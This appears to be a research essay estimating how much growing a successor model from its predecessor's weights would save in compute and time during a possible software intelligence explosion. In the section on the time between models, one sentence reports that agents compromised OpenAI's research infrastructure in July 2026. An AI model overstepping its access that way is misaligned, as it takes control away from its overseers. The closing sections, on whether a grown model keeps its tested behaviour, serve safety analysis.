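Suppose a predecessor was trained with C operations and its successor would need r times as many if trained from scratch. If growing the successor from the predecessor's weights saves those C operations, it saves 1/r of the successor's training compute. That is 50% if the successor uses twice as much compute as the predecessor and 10% if it uses ten times as much. If training methods have become a times as efficient since the predecessor's run, a developer could now reproduce the predecessor with C/a operations, so reusing its weights saves only 1/(ar).

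| Successor's compute relative to its predecessor's | Same methods | Methods 3 times as efficient | Methods 10 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 4 times | 25% | 8% | 2.5% |
| 10 times | 10% | 3% | 1% |

The percentage of compute saved does not grow along a chain of successors either. If methods stay the same and each model needs twice the compute of the last (r = 2), training four models from scratch takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units. If each model inherits everything from the last, the whole chain takes 8 units, a saving of 47%. With r = 10, the totals are 1,111 and 1,000 units, a saving of 10%.

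This illustration's main assumption is that old compute counts one for one, but it could count for more or less. The assumption roughly fits Wang, Ding and colleagues' comparison at equal total compute. The slower learning seen after long training would make old compute count for less. The stacking experiments suggest it could count for more, but their base models were only lightly trained, while a previous flagship would be fully trained.

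Successors don't always take more compute to train. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its larger predecessor. Growth cannot turn a large model into a smaller one, so a developer building a smaller successor would need distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one.

During a software intelligence explosion, the compute for each run might hardly grow, since the number of processors is fixed. With r = 1, inheritance saves 1/a of the compute. That is 25% if the developer waits until methods are four times as efficient before training a successor, and 80% if it updates the model after each 25% improvement. Inheritance is therefore most useful to a developer who makes frequent small updates, with Davidson's continually retrained AI as the extreme case. Such updates would be wasteful if each one meant training from scratch.

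### What growth cannot shorten

A new model can inherit its predecessor's weights only where they fit the new design, and an automated researcher would be looking for better designs. Davidson expects it to invent techniques as important as the mixture of experts, and probably some as important as the transformer. After changing the attention layers and experts, Upstage could copy weights for only 2.3% of Solar Open 2. Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also makes inheriting weights harder, because each row of the old token table belongs to a token that may no longer exist.

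Better data is easier to combine with inherited weights, because a developer can train old weights on new data without changing the network. *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most recent software progress may have come from data. Growing a model within a single training run also avoids the problem of fitting old weights to a new design, since the small starting model can have the new architecture and tokenizer from the start.

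A training run takes up only part of the time between models. After pretraining, developers post-train the model with reinforcement learning and other methods, then test it. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. Safety problems can add further delay. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

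Davidson estimated in 2025 that one to two years passed between leading models, including about three months of training. Saving 20% of a 100-day run would shorten a one-year cycle by 20 days, or 5%, and saving 80% would shorten it by 22%. The gain would be smaller if other work on the successor took place during the run.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. If growth reduced only the cost of final runs, a 20% saving would free 2% to 5% of these budgets, and an 80% saving would free 8% to 18%.

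Growth could also reduce the compute needed for some experiments, such as comparing training datasets on a large model. It would be less suitable for testing a new architecture, because a developer could not easily tell whether a good result came from the design or from the inherited weights.

Better AI researchers could make the final run a larger share of the total. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran every participant's experiments on a single processor. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt's score with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

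Suppose a company now spends 10 units of compute on the final run and 90 on experiments. If its AI researcher can get the same experimental results with 2.3 times less compute, the experiments take 39 units and the final run's share of the total doubles to 20%. A saving on that run would then matter more. But the company might well use the freed compute for more experiments, which would keep the final run's share at 10%.

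*TasteVal* is only partial evidence about automated research, because its tasks have quick, reliable scores and its problems are chosen in advance. When Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions, they found no component that was new to the literature. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. That may still be enough to improve growth recipes, since much of the work is choosing when to grow a network, by how much and at what learning rate.

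Growth can also save a smaller fraction of training time than of compute, as it did in Zou and colleagues' tests of stacking and LiGO. A small model may leave some of a large cluster's processors idle. But processors must compute a network's layers one after another, so a shallow base model could take less time per step even when adding processors no longer helps. Growth experiments on small clusters can't show which effect would be larger at the frontier.

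### Continuing to train the same model

A developer can avoid most of these problems by training the model further without changing its size. All the weights carry over to the same architecture, and there are no new parts to bring into use. The research review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) names repeated post-training as a possible way around slow training runs, but reports no direct evidence of how much slow steps like these would hold back progress.

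According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and semiconductors, OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If that is right, 18 months of gains in its flagship models came from post-training and more reinforcement learning, and developers can make a good deal of progress without growing a model or pretraining a new one.

Davidson notes that post-training and more efficient ways of running models could allow very fast progress without a new training run from scratch. His spreadsheet leaves this route out of the version with retraining. Such progress belongs closer to his 5-month case than his 16-month one.

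The drawback of further training the same model is that its size stays fixed, and so does the part of the loss that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula attributes to having too few parameters. That formula describes pretraining and may not apply to reinforcement learning, but a model of fixed size presumably reaches some limit there too. Growth would be most useful once further training brings little improvement, if the model's design is still worth keeping.

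### Whether a grown successor keeps its predecessor's behaviour

A developer who has tested one model thoroughly would like those results to hold for its successor. A function-preserving growth step guarantees this only at the moment of growth, because further training changes the weights. In the LEMON experiments, the learning rate that kept the old function intact for longer led to a worse final model, so preserving behaviour and learning well may conflict.

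The growth experiments on language models described in earlier sections mainly measured loss and benchmark scores. These measures can show that a grown model is as capable as its predecessor, but not that it refuses the same requests or follows instructions in the same way. Many of the models also had no post-training, when developers teach most of that behaviour. The early version that Wang, Ding and colleagues recommend growing from would predate the flagship's post-training, so the successor would need its own.

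Game-playing agents provide some evidence that inherited habits can last. Wang, Guo and colleagues' agent, for example, refused a card that had been restored. But that network had not grown, and the habit was harmful. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and inherited weights would be little reason to skip those tests.

### Whether retraining will be a serious brake

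Davidson thinks retraining will slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it. He thinks the explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months unless training runs already take a month or less, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. His argument assumes that a developer can spread a run over enough processors to finish it quickly. If developers can't do this, he writes, retraining could slow progress much more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 Epoch AI report titled *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

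Others expect the amount of training compute to matter more than the waiting time. *The least understood driver of AI progress* points to innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of software progress comes from such innovations, it will slow when training compute stops growing, however good the AI researcher is. The essay leans against an explosion for this reason, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

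Davidson accepts that this could block an explosion. In his model with Houlden, progress accelerates only if software efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Their median estimate is that efficiency doubles 1.2 times. He suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would reduce the estimate to 0.6, below the threshold of one.

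A shortage of compute for experiments could also slow progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace research compute with more thinking. In its baseline model, they can do so easily, so compute need not hold back progress. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, they can hardly do so at all. The data are too limited to show which model is right.

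Growth would help under either view, but not by enough to settle the disagreement. Davidson and Houlden equate three years of recent AI progress with a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or about ten doublings. A 20% reduction in training compute gives a third of a doubling. Even an 80% reduction gives only 2.3 doublings, so the AI researcher would need other improvements to provide the rest.
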